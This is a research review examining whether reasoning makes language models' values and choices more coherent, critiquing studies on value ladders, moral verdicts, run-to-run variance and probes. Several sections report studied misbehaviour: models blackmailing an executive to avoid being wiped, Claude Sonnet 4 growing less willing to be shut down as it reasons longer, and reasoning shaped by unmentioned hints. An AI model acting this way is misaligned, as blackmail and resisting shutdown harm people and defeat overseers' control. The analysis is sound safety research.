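A series can pass without rising. If a model always chooses the ladder option at all seven steps, its win rates are all 1.00, so they never fall. A model might reasonably prefer any degree of human happiness to ten dollars, so this isn't incoherent, but the series doesn't test whether the model responds to the improvements. If reasoning makes choices more decisive, more series could become flat, which would raise strict monotonicity even if the model followed the steps no better.

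The fall in upward trends fits this explanation. With reasoning on, the share of series with a significant trend was lower in all six models, by 3.3 to 15.3 percentage points. Opus 4.6 had the highest strict monotonicity in the study but the fewest significant trends, and Ajayi and colleagues describe its average curve as "notably flat". With reasoning off, 76.0% of its series passed the strict monotonicity test and only 63.5% had a significant trend, so at least 12.5% passed without one. With reasoning on, at least 22.1% did.

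The published figures also limit how much of each gain could come from flat series. If M is the share of series that pass and S is the share with a significant trend, the share that does both is at least M + S − 100% and at most the smaller of M and S. For GPT-5.4 Nano, this share was at most 25.3% with reasoning off and at least 58.2 + 76.8 − 100 = 35.0% with reasoning on. Nano's share of series that rose significantly and never fell therefore increased by at least 9.7 points. For the other five models, the possible ranges overlap, so the share could have risen or fallen.

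The supplement does not give a count of flat series, which would settle much of this. It defines several measures that would help, including how often a fall between steps is larger than chance would explain, but reports no results for them.

Another test in the study produced results more favorable to reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict choices from the step and the alternative, then tested it on pairs it had not seen. Its score, AUC, is the probability that it gives a higher prediction to a random trial in which the language model chose the ladder option than to a random trial in which it did not. Reasoning raised the AUC for all six language models, including GLM-4.5 Hybrid.

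Part of that score comes from knowing the alternative, since almost any option beats a weak alternative. To isolate the effect of the steps, the researchers shuffled the step labels and refitted the model. With reasoning on, the advantage of the true labels over shuffled ones grew in four models but shrank in GPT-5.4 Mini and Nemotron. Reasoning made choices more predictable in every model, but not always because the choices followed the steps more closely.

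### Did reasoning reveal values or create them?

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning brings out values the model learned in training but failed to apply. They argue that if reasoning created coherence, it would help most where coherence was lowest. Instead, with reasoning on, GPT-5.4 Standard improved from 56% to 90% on ladders about life and species, where it was already most coherent, and only from 7% to 10% on religion.

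The religion result is too small to support this argument. Only one of the 100 ladders concerned religion, which gives 30 series for each model, so the increase from 7% to 10% means that three series passed instead of two. The larger gain on life and species might also include many flat series, because reasoning could lead a model to always choose saving a species over a minor benefit.

By Ajayi and colleagues' own rule, the comparison between models would instead suggest that reasoning creates coherence. Nano began with the lowest score and gained the most, which they interpret as reasoning compensating for limited capacity. But the rule is doubtful, because a model with more room to improve may gain more whether reasoning reveals its values or creates them.

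The best support for their conclusion is that Nano, even with reasoning off, picked the better of two steps on the same ladder 95.8% of the time, so it could already recognize their order. Reasoning may have helped it apply that order when an alternative from outside the ladder was present. But ranking intense happiness above mild happiness doesn't determine how much either is worth compared with an alligator's life, and the model might work that out only while reasoning.

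Mazeika and colleagues trained simple predictors, called linear probes, to estimate the utilities of outcomes from a model's internal activity, and these worked better in larger models. For a better test, researchers could fit such probes with reasoning off and check whether they predict the same model's choices after reasoning better than its immediate answers do. If so, that would support the idea that reasoning reveals existing values.

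Ajayi and colleagues also use the differences between subjects to argue that training data cause the incoherence. Across the nine models tested without reasoning, strict monotonicity averaged 38% for personal freedom, 40% for religion and 68% for life and species. They suggest that models reproduce human disagreement about freedom and religion, and that random noise would have affected every subject equally. But noise causes more reversals when two options are close in value, so it would lower strict monotonicity more in subjects whose ladders have smaller steps. Personal freedom had only three ladders, and life and species had only four, so a few badly spaced ladders could produce much of the difference.

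The study also tested GLM-4.5 Base, a checkpoint from before GLM-4.5 was trained as an assistant. It scored 10.1%, compared with 79.5% for GLM-4.5 Hybrid with reasoning off. Ajayi and colleagues see this as strong support for the view that a base model contains many characters and that later training selects among them.

However, the researchers scored the base model by the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, while the other models wrote their answers. Suppose a model's probabilities of choosing the ladder option at the seven steps are 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.93, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97. If the researchers use these numbers directly, the series fails at the fourth step, where the probability drops. If the model always gives its more probable answer, every win rate is 1.00 and the series passes. This difference could account for a large part of the gap, depending on how the researchers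 turned the base model's probabilities into win rates.

The base model's other results fit a pattern of general improvement with many small reversals. A significant upward trend appeared in 87.4% of its series, the second-highest share in the study. The supplement says the base model's trend runs in the wrong direction, but this can't be true of most series, because the test counts only upward trends. The score of 10.1% is therefore weak evidence that later training made GLM-4.5 more coherent, and doesn't show that the base model contained many characters.

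### Changed verdicts and changed reasons

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared individual judgments, so it can show which ones changed, unlike a ladder score. The test used 100 moral scenarios, including trolley problems, harmless taboo violations and gene-editing dilemmas. Five models judged each scenario three times with reasoning off and three times with it on. They also labeled the ethical framework they were using, such as utilitarianism or deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules.

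Unlike Ajayi and colleagues, Madur used the same prompt in both settings. The prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so a model with reasoning off could not use its explanation to work out the verdict. A judgment counted as changed if the majority of the three answers changed.

| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Stated framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
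| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Madur concludes that reasoning more often changes a model's stated rationale than its verdict. But the models' answers also varied when the setting stayed the same. Depending on the model and setting, the three verdicts disagreed on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, and the three framework labels disagreed on 4 to 22. The framework changes that Madur attributes to reasoning fall within that range, so many of them might be due to variation between runs alone.

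The verdicts give a somewhat clearer result, because a majority of three answers is steadier than a single answer. Between two batches of three answers from the same setting, chance should change the majority, on average, in at most two-thirds as many scenarios as show any disagreement among three answers. Even if 7 scenarios showed disagreement, chance would change fewer than 5 verdicts on average. The changes in DeepSeek and Qwen are therefore probably more than noise, although the 95% intervals (3 to 14% for DeepSeek and 4 to 15% for Qwen) do not rule it out. Claude and Gemini each changed only one verdict in 100, which gives no sign of an effect.

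A changed verdict also doesn't show which setting is more coherent. A model could be equally consistent with and without reasoning but apply different values in each setting. Madur's set includes two smaller tests that address coherence more directly.

In the first test, each model judged ten scenarios in two wordings. Across all five models, 2 of the 50 pairs received contradictory verdicts with reasoning off and 4 with it on. The second test used ten scenarios with three versions each, which differed in details such as a person's nationality, religion or criminal history. Reasoning reduced the inconsistent sets from 9 of 50 to 5. DeepSeek improved most, from three inconsistent sets to one. Madur considers the improvement substantial enough to make reasoning a defensible default where fairness matters, but no model changed by more than two sets. Some of the details, such as criminal history,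 might also be legitimate reasons for a different verdict.

Madur's main finding is about agreement between models, not coherence within one. With reasoning off, the five models were not unanimous on 21 scenarios. On these scenarios, an average of 5.4 of the ten pairs of models gave matching answers with reasoning off, and 6.7 did with reasoning on. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.08 to 0.23. But the 95% interval for this increase runs from −0.05 to 0.36, which includes zero.

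Madur selected scenarios on which the models had disagreed in one round of answers, so agreement on them would probably improve somewhat even if reasoning did nothing. Some of the disagreement was probably accidental, and accidental disagreement tends to shrink when the models answer again. For the same reason, a few unanimous scenarios should stop being unanimous, and four of the other 79 did gain a dissenter. Across all 100 scenarios, alpha rose only from 0.78 to 0.79. A fairer test would use one batch of answers to select the disputed scenarios, then compare two new batches, one with reasoning and one without.

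### What the switch isolates

Testing the same model with reasoning off and on can show whether reasoning is a source of incoherence, because the weights stay fixed. But the amount of reasoning varies widely between models. In Madur's test, Qwen produced about 80 times as many reasoning tokens as Claude. The two models that produced the most reasoning also changed the most verdicts, but Gemini produced six times as much as GPT-5.5 and changed fewer verdicts than it did. Because the five models come from five companies and have different weights, the test can't separate the effect of reasoning length from the effect of the weights.

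The meaning of "off" also varies. Madur could not turn Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning off completely and used its minimal setting instead, so the model's results may have changed little partly because the test compared a little reasoning with slightly more. Even turning reasoning off completely does not show how a model would behave if developers had never trained it to reason. A model trained mainly to deliberate might answer unusually badly when it has to respond at once, and some of the gain from reasoning would then come from returning the model to its normal use.

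Madur found that GPT-5.5 used an average of 84 reasoning tokens at medium effort, so many of GPT-5.4's deliberations might have fitted within the ladder study's output limits of 150 or 200 tokens. This is only mild reassurance, because Ajayi and colleagues used high effort and an earlier model.

Results from small models are another reason not to generalize from GPT-5.4. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports a test of four open models, each with about eight or nine billion parameters, with and without an instruction to explain their reasoning before choosing. With the instruction, position bias was stronger in three of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate rose from 0.172 to 2.628, where zero means no bias. In Qwen 3 8B, it went from 0.305 to −1.141, so the model switched to favouring the opposite position. The choices also generally became more deterministic, which could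 enlarge the estimated bias without changing its cause but could not reverse its direction.

In these models, reasoning introduced or strengthened a preference for the option in one position, regardless of its content. The instruction to explain changed the prompt, so the result may not apply to models with a built-in reasoning mode. Ajayi and colleagues would have missed this effect in their main scores because they combined the answers from both orders. A model that always chose the first option after reasoning would have a win rate of 50% at every step and pass every series.

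Neither Madur nor the economic study repeated the ladder test, so the large gains for GPT-5.4 rest on one study. Repeating it on newer models may be harder, because some no longer have an "off" setting. Madur had to leave out Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's flagship at the time, because it did not support even the minimal setting. With such models, researchers can only compare different amounts of reasoning.

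## Repeated runs and the length of reasoning

Running one model on the same question many times, with its weights and reasoning setting fixed, shows how much its answers vary by chance. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses such runs to test the hot mess hypothesis, which co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023. Under this hypothesis, more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, meaning that a single goal explains less of what they do. If this is true of AI, the failures of advanced systems will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

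The main finding was that models' errors became less consistent the longer they reasoned. This can be true even though five of six models scored higher with reasoning on in the ladder test, because that test compared reasoning on with reasoning off, not longer reasoning with shorter reasoning.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

A model that keeps getting a question wrong may give the same wrong answer each time or a different one. Statisticians split this error into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes between runs. They normally measure both across many copies of a model, each trained separately. Hägele and colleagues instead ran a single trained model repeatedly.

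Suppose a question has options A to D. Write each run's answer as a list f of four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and write the correct answer the same way as y. If f̄ is the average of the lists over all runs, then

average of ‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + average of ‖f − f̄‖²,

or error = bias² + variance. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, with both added up over all the questions. It runs from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when none is.

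If A is correct and a model chooses A twice and B eight times, the average list is (0.2, 0.8, 0, 0). Its squared distance from (1, 0, 0, 0) is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28, which is the squared bias. Each wrong answer adds 2 to the error and each right one adds nothing, so eight wrong answers in ten runs give an average error of 1.60. The remaining 0.32 is variance. A second model that spreads its answers over all four options can be right equally often and still have more than twice the error-incoherence:

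| Answers in ten runs | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A twice, B eight times | 1.28 | 0.32 | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| A twice, B and C three times each, D twice | 0.86 | 0.74 | 1.60 | 0.46 |

Hägele and colleagues mostly report a version based on the logarithms of probabilities, but the squared-error version showed similar patterns.

The share of a model's error that counts as incoherent does not show how large the error is. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It would almost never be wrong, yet nearly all of its error would count as incoherent. A broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model, but still thought the first model would be much less worrying than one with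 a large bias, because any wrong goal it pursued would vary between runs.

For value incoherence, variance is more useful than the ratio, and calculating it doesn't require a correct answer. When every run ends in a single choice, the variance equals the chance that two independent runs disagree, which is 32% for the first model in the table and 74% for the second.

### Longer reasoning and scattered errors

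Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety. Each model answered each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, they ran each question three times with each of ten sets of example questions in the prompt, so some of the variance there comes from changes in the prompt.

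When the researchers grouped questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, error-incoherence rose with length across the tasks, more steeply for some models than for others. But models also reason longer about harder questions and get more of them wrong. One commenter on RobertM's post called the result trivial, arguing that harder questions cause more mistakes and that there is no reason for a consistent wrong goal to grow with them.

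To control for difficulty, the researchers split the runs on each GPQA question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the half with longer reasoning. Splitting the SWE-bench runs by number of actions gave a similar result.

This still doesn't show that reasoning longer makes answers less consistent. According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* (2026), a long argument may be able to justify more of the options than a short one, in which case the effect would come from the questions rather than the models. A more serious problem for identifying the source of incoherence is that doubt could cause both the length and the scatter. Suppose a model usually settles quickly on B, but in some runs it doubts B, writes more and ends on A, C or D. The long runs will then vary more even if the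 extra writing had no effect. Equal accuracy doesn't rule this out, because answers can scatter without becoming more or less accurate, as the two models in the table show. Some sets of example questions might also lengthen the reasoning and change the answer.

Changing the reasoning budget is a better test, because the researcher sets it before the run. On GPQA, larger budgets raised accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself made answers vary more, larger budgets should have increased error-incoherence. However, a budget controls length only loosely, and developers don't publish how it works. Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help models go back and correct mistakes. To look for signs of this, they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" while reasoning. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, and on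 MMLU a higher count went with more error-incoherence.

Averaging several runs, known as ensembling, had a larger effect. The researchers ran o4-mini 320 times on each GPQA question and averaged its answers in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. Averaging ten runs of the second model in the table would cut its variance from 0.74 to 0.074 and its error-incoherence to about 0.08, but the average would still give the correct option only 20% of the weight. For values, ensembling would give a steadier answer without showing that the model holds a steady value. It is also impractical when each run takes an irreversible action.

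### Do larger models scatter more?

The evidence is weaker for the hot mess hypothesis, which is about intelligence. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and somewhat higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models did not become less consistent with size on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

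Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance. The paper also included Sohl-Dickstein's earlier survey, in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent.

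RobertM objected that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein replied that error-incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three settings. One was the survey, which measured opinions. The other used the small imitation models, which always chose their most probable output, so their variance came from different starting points and not from repeated runs. The mixed result is the only direct evidence about language models answering the same question repeatedly.

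The researchers changed their wording in response to the criticism. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the accompanying blog post, which he said they had written much more hastily than the paper. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. In a comment under RobertM's post, one of the paper's authors conceded that "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

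### What the safety questions measure

Varying answers to a chemistry question show that a model is unsure about chemistry, but they reveal little about its values. The safety questions, from a collection by Perez and colleagues, are more relevant. They cover, for example, whether a model would accept being switched off or having its training objective changed. The answers are still statements about imagined situations, and a model that hid its aims could give the safe answer every time.

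In the multiple-choice version, the target was the answer the collection labels as safe. Bias therefore measures how consistently a model departs from that label. A model that objected in every run to being switched off would have a large bias, but its answers would be perfectly coherent.

Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on these questions too, most clearly on those about survival. Hägele and colleagues describe some of the other results as noisy and show only the question sets with noticeable trends, so the published results probably overstate how general the pattern is. They also print a series of Sonnet 4's answers to a question about being disconnected, in which the model switches between the two options in almost every run. They chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the data.

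When a question has only two options, error-incoherence can be misleading. Let p be the share of runs in which the model chooses the safe option. Then

bias² = 2(1 − p)², variance = 2p(1 − p), error = 2(1 − p),

and error-incoherence is simply p. A model that accepts being switched off in 40% of runs scores 0.40, and one that accepts in 60% scores 0.60. Yet in both cases two runs disagree 48% of the time. On a single question of this kind, a rising score means that the model gives more safe answers, whether or not it has become less consistent. The logarithmic version behind the published scores also depends only on p when there are two options.

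The score is more informative across a set of questions. Suppose a model gives the safe answer half the time over ten questions. If it always does so on five of them and never on the other five, it has a firm position on each question, and its error-incoherence is 0. If it does so in half its runs on every question, it has no firm position on any of them, and the score is 0.5. But a change in the score could come from a change in either consistency or safety, so studies of values should report the variance separately from the score.

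In the open-ended version, the researchers removed the options and let the model write its own answer. They could not measure bias without a target answer, so they measured how much the 30 answers varied. They used a text embedding model to turn each answer into a point, with similar meanings close together, and measured how far the points spread around their average. With a few exceptions, the spread grew as the reasoning became longer.

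This is the most direct evidence that longer reasoning is associated with less consistent expressed values, but it has two weaknesses. First, two answers that both accept being switched off still lie some distance apart if they are worded differently, so part of the spread could be style. Classifying each answer by its stance, as Bhatia and colleagues did, would separate changes in stance from changes in wording. Second, reasoning length was measured as total output tokens, which include the answer, so a model that wrote longer and more varied answers would seem to have reasoned longer.

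Even a real change of stance between runs may have causes other than indifference. A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that choosing at random is the best strategy in many games, so variation isn't always a fault. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) argues that in most long runs the model's values are intact and it has lost track of something it read earlier. The paper suggests repeating the relevant information just before the decision to see whether the behaviour improves, but does not run this test. Its explanation suits long coding tasks better than two-sentence questions, which give the model little to forget.

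### Long reasoning that moves a stance

The weights stay fixed between runs, which suggests that variance comes from reasoning. But reasoning can also change bias, so training alone may not explain it. This happens when a longer line of reasoning leads a model to the same new answer every time. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found a possible example in the same set of survival questions.

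They varied the amount of reasoning by changing the token budget and adding phrases such as "think harder" to the prompt. For Claude models, the budgets ran from zero, with reasoning off, to 16,384 tokens. As reasoning increased, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 was willing to be switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose slightly for OpenAI's o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed at about 71 or 72% for DeepSeek R1. Reasoning affected the models differently, as it did in the ladder test.

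These percentages don't fully separate a change of stance from random variation. On a question with two options, added randomness pulls the share of each answer towards 50%. Sonnet 4's share fell to slightly below 50%, so randomness could explain most of the change but not all. o3's share rose only a little, but away from 50%, which added randomness would not cause. With only three runs at each budget, it would be hard to tell whether the model's answers had switched on some questions or become less consistent on many.

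The text of the answers is stronger evidence of a change of stance. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation. With the smallest nonzero reasoning budget, it acknowledged some preference for continuing but discussed it in practical terms. With the largest budget, it often described reluctance and concern about losing the ability to help people, but it also questioned whether these feelings were real or simulated.

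A similar shift appeared when Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades from facts about their lives, a task unrelated to values. As it reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. Longer reasoning can evidently change how much weight a model gives each consideration, which could also alter its answer to a moral question.

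The survival result supports only a narrow conclusion. Gema and colleagues tested 15 sets of safety questions and focused on survival because its trends were clear, while most of the others were flat or noisy. Only Sonnet 4 showed a consistent fall on the survival questions. On questions about accepting correction, several models gave fewer safe answers with reasoning turned on, but their answers changed little as the reasoning got longer.

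### Checking answers against each other

Measuring bias requires a correct answer, but an observer can check whether a model's answers agree with each other without one. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, did this for probability judgments. Seven recent models read a short set of records and estimated how likely an event X was. In separate calls, they also estimated the probability of each possible hidden cause z, and of X given each cause. The law of total probability requires

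P(X) = the sum over all z of P(z) × P(X given z).

In one item, several sources of varying reliability report on whether a textile plant will close. One of them, a newspaper, has a 25.8% chance of being careful. The probability that the plant closes is 11.4% if the newspaper is careful and 37.4% if it is not, so the overall probability is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. A model that gave all the parts correctly but put the overall probability at 35% would contradict itself. Potash measures the gap between the two overall probabilities in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Here the gap would be about 0.2.

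The average gap ranged from 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, and models that reasoned longer did not tend to have smaller gaps. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, though they used only 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer. DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900 and was third most coherent. These models differ in much more than reasoning length, so Potash also compared three wordings of the same question within each model. Answers to the wording that led to more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent. The correlations between reasoning length and gap size ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and all seven 95% intervals included zero.

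Potash did not ask the models to reason longer. Length varied naturally, as in the median split, so the study can't show what a larger reasoning budget would do. It may also have missed a modest effect, since it had 83 cases with three wordings each. Every case combined at least five separate answers, so one unusually long piece of reasoning would have had little influence on the total. But the study shows that a relationship between length and inconsistency need not appear in every kind of judgment.

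Potash also used the three wordings to separate gaps that changed with the wording from gaps that persisted. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap of 0.26, but the persistent part was 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini. Averaging several answers would therefore remove more of GLM's incoherence than of Gemini's, although the intervals for the two estimates overlap.

A similar test could work for values. If a language model's choices come from a single scale of utilities, then under a common statistical model of choice, the log-odds of preferring A to C should equal the log-odds of preferring A to B plus the log-odds of preferring B to C. A difference between the two sides that persisted across wordings and repeated runs would be evidence of incoherent values, and the test wouldn't require anyone to decide which answer was right.

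### Why reasoning can help while the longest runs scatter

Turning reasoning on or raising its budget changes the setting for every run, whereas comparing long runs with short ones groups runs afterwards by length, which depends partly on how the model's reasoning happened to go. In an invented example, a model gives its usual answer to a question in 70% of runs with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it does so in 95% of the shorter half of runs and 65% of the longer half. Reasoning has raised overall consistency from 70% to 80%, even though the longer runs are less consistent than runs without reasoning.

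The two kinds of study also measured different things. A model whose win rate climbs steadily from 10% to 90% passes the ladder test, even though its answers vary from run to run at every step. Reasoning could therefore improve a model's ladder score without making its answers more repeatable.

Difficulty affects comparisons between questions, and when the questions are about values, difficulty is hard to separate from indifference. A model may reason for a long time about two options because it values them almost equally, and then choose each about half the time. That would produce long reasoning and high variance without any incoherence. The median split avoids this problem by comparing runs of the same question, but it doesn't show whether longer reasoning caused the variance or the model wrote more in the runs where it was already undecided.

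To test whether longer reasoning causes incoherence, researchers could choose value questions on which a model has a clear preference and randomly assign each run a reasoning budget, from zero upwards. If runs with large budgets disagreed with each other more often than runs with small budgets, longer reasoning would be a source of incoherence. If they agreed equally often but favoured a different option, longer reasoning would have changed the model's stance.

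## Whether the written reasoning produces the choice

A model's choice may change when a researcher turns reasoning on, but this does not show that the written argument caused the change. The extra text gives the model more computation before it answers, which could change the choice regardless of the argument's content. A model could also lean towards an answer from the start and write an argument to fit it. The few verdicts that changed in Madur's test are compatible with any of these explanations.

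A model may make contradictory choices in two runs because its written reasoning differed between them. If the reasoning doesn't produce the choice, the contradiction has another origin, and the reasoning only makes the choices look considered. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by changing the text of the reasoning, predicting choices before the reasoning starts, and checking whether the values a model states also appear in its advice.

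### Removing a reason and running the rest again

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studies a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant reads a company's email and learns that an executive plans to wipe it that afternoon and is having an affair. Models sometimes threaten to expose the affair, and their reasoning can include statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." A reader could naturally take such a statement as the motive for the threat.

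To test this, the researchers collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each of four open models. They cut the reasoning off before a given sentence and had the model continue from there 100 times, a method called resampling. Another model sorted the outcomes into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. The effect of a sentence is the difference between the outcomes with and without it:

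effect = the sum over outcomes a of P(a without it) × ln(P(a without it) / P(a with it)).

A sentence's measured effect is zero if removing it changes nothing. However, the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the idea did not reappear, counted the attempts, and measured the effect only in those runs.

Statements about self-preservation took about one to four attempts to remove, fewer than any other type of sentence, and their effect was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were just two outcomes, a fall in the blackmail rate from 50% to 46% would give an effect of about 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive a threat, were harder to remove and had larger effects.

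The result for plans is less informative than it looks, because runs in which no blackmail plan appears will rarely end in blackmail, whatever causes the blackmail. Selecting runs this way tends to exaggerate a sentence's effect, so the tiny effect of self-preservation statements is more convincing.

That result doesn't show that the models had no drive to survive. The emails could evoke such a drive without any sentence stating it, and removing the sentence leaves both the emails and the weights in place. Macar and colleagues describe this as a null finding and don't treat it as definitive. But it suggests that two runs can cite different motives without the difference much affecting what the model does.

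Macar and colleagues did change the models' choices by inserting other sentences, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences they wrote, or took from other models or other runs, had effects close to zero. Effects were much larger when they sampled the model's own next sentence until one had the intended meaning, and some of these insertions stopped blackmail completely. In the blackmail scenario, about a quarter of the borrowed and handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the surrounding reasoning, compared with 11% of the model's own. So when a handwritten edit fails to change a choice, the model may have ignored it.

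The text before the inserted sentence was the same, so this is good evidence that written reasoning can cause a choice. It is less clear which part of the sentence matters, because a sentence that expresses an ethical concern may also state a decision not to blackmail anyone.

Part of a prompt can also influence a model's answer through written reasoning that never mentions it. Researchers gave a DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They took reasoning that had led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small steps in the reasoning, which then influenced the answer.

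A hiring experiment suggests that social bias can work the same way. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in names suggesting a Black woman or a White man. On average, the sentences in its reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions, though the result was statistically significant for only five of eight résumés. The figure also comes from a regression without resampling, so some sentences may have accompanied the decision without causing it.

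### Predicting the choice before the reasoning starts

Researchers can train probes to predict a model's eventual answer before it has written any reasoning. The probes use the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) at the end of the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues used similar probes to estimate utilities.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five small models. In one task the models judged whether a social interaction was acceptable, and in another whether a conclusion followed from its premises. They scored the probes by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores were between 0.993 and 0.998 on the social task and between 0.688 and 0.878 on the logic task, so early answers were easier to predict on the social task. Reasoning also helped less there, changing accuracy by less than three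 percentage points in every model, while on the logic task it raised one model's accuracy from 65% to 90%.

A probe can predict a model's moral judgment before the model has made it. If a model almost always concludes after reasoning that theft is wrong, a probe that detects theft in the question will predict the verdict even if the reasoning fully determines it. Cox and colleagues think their probes detect general concepts, such as implausibility, from which an observer can infer the answer.

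They therefore tested whether these activations affect the answer. While the model wrote, they pushed its activations in the direction that the probe associated with the opposite answer, a method called steering. This often flipped the answer, and more often than an equally large push in a random direction did. Some models then made up facts to support the new answer, for example that Lionel Messi plays basketball. But the push continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have partly affected the answer directly rather than through the written reasoning. Steering also had little success in the one model they tested that had been trained to reason.

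A model's early answer need not be final. The clearest evidence comes from a task about spotting anachronisms. The probes predicted the models' answers almost perfectly, yet every model changed its answer more than half the time when the researchers replaced its reasoning with a misleading argument. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly didn't need their own reasoning.

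Some models trained to reason also make choices that can be predicted early, although the evidence is not about moral choices. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, predicted whether two models would call a software tool to handle a request. Predictions made before reasoning began had an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both sets of requests. The AUC dipped early in the reasoning and rose to nearly 1 by the end. The early and late predictions agreed more than 80% of the time, so reasoning could still change a sizeable minority of choices.

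Steering flipped 7% to 79% of these choices, depending on the model and the set of requests. In one example, Qwen3-4B was asked to play the song "Baby Shark" but had only a volume control. It normally explained that it couldn't play music, but after steering it argued for setting the volume to 100 and did so. Turning reasoning on did not protect the model. At the strongest setting on one set of requests, steering produced an unwanted tool call in 62% of cases with reasoning on and 29% with it off. Steering was applied throughout the text, so longer reasoning may have given it more chances to change the choice.

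In *Why2Speak* (2026), which examines decisions about whether to intervene, the decision signal appeared only late in the reasoning. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) shows that a probe placed partway through the reasoning, just before the model mentions an option, may detect that option even if the model later rejects it. In another setting, the signal for the final answer was stronger, so researchers need to test for both the option about to be mentioned and the final answer.

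An early probe cannot explain why two runs of the same prompt end differently. The activations before the first sampled token are the same in both runs, apart from tiny numerical differences, so the probe makes the same prediction for both. The difference must arise later, as the model samples its reasoning and answer. Early probes could still help explain contradictions between different questions, such as the cycle involving the athlete, the executive and the old woman. If the early predictions for the three pairs already formed the cycle, the model would not need written reasoning to produce it. Neither Cox and colleagues nor Esakkiraja and colleagues ran this test.

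### Moral reasoning compared with other text

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tests whether the content of reasoning matters by comparing reasoning with unrelated text of the same length. In its scenarios, an incentive pushes a model to act against its own moral judgment. Before acting, the model either thinks about what is at stake or does a non-moral task.

Llama 3.1's tendency to choose the violating action was 0.30 times as high after moral reasoning as after the non-moral task, and OLMo-3's was 0.72 times as high. The tasks were equally long, so extra computation alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The ratios were almost the same without the incentive (0.32 and 0.73), so moral reasoning seems to have reduced violations in general, not just those made under pressure. Part of the reduction may come from mentioning a moral rule. For OLMo-3, naming the rule alone produced about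 a third of the effect, although that estimate is imprecise and a token limit cut the model's reasoning short.

*Think Before You Lie: How Reasoning Leads to Honesty* (2026) compares immediate choices between honesty and deception with choices made after 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of deliberation. Varying the amount of reasoning shows whether deliberation affects the choice, but can't by itself separate the effect of the argument from the effect of its length.

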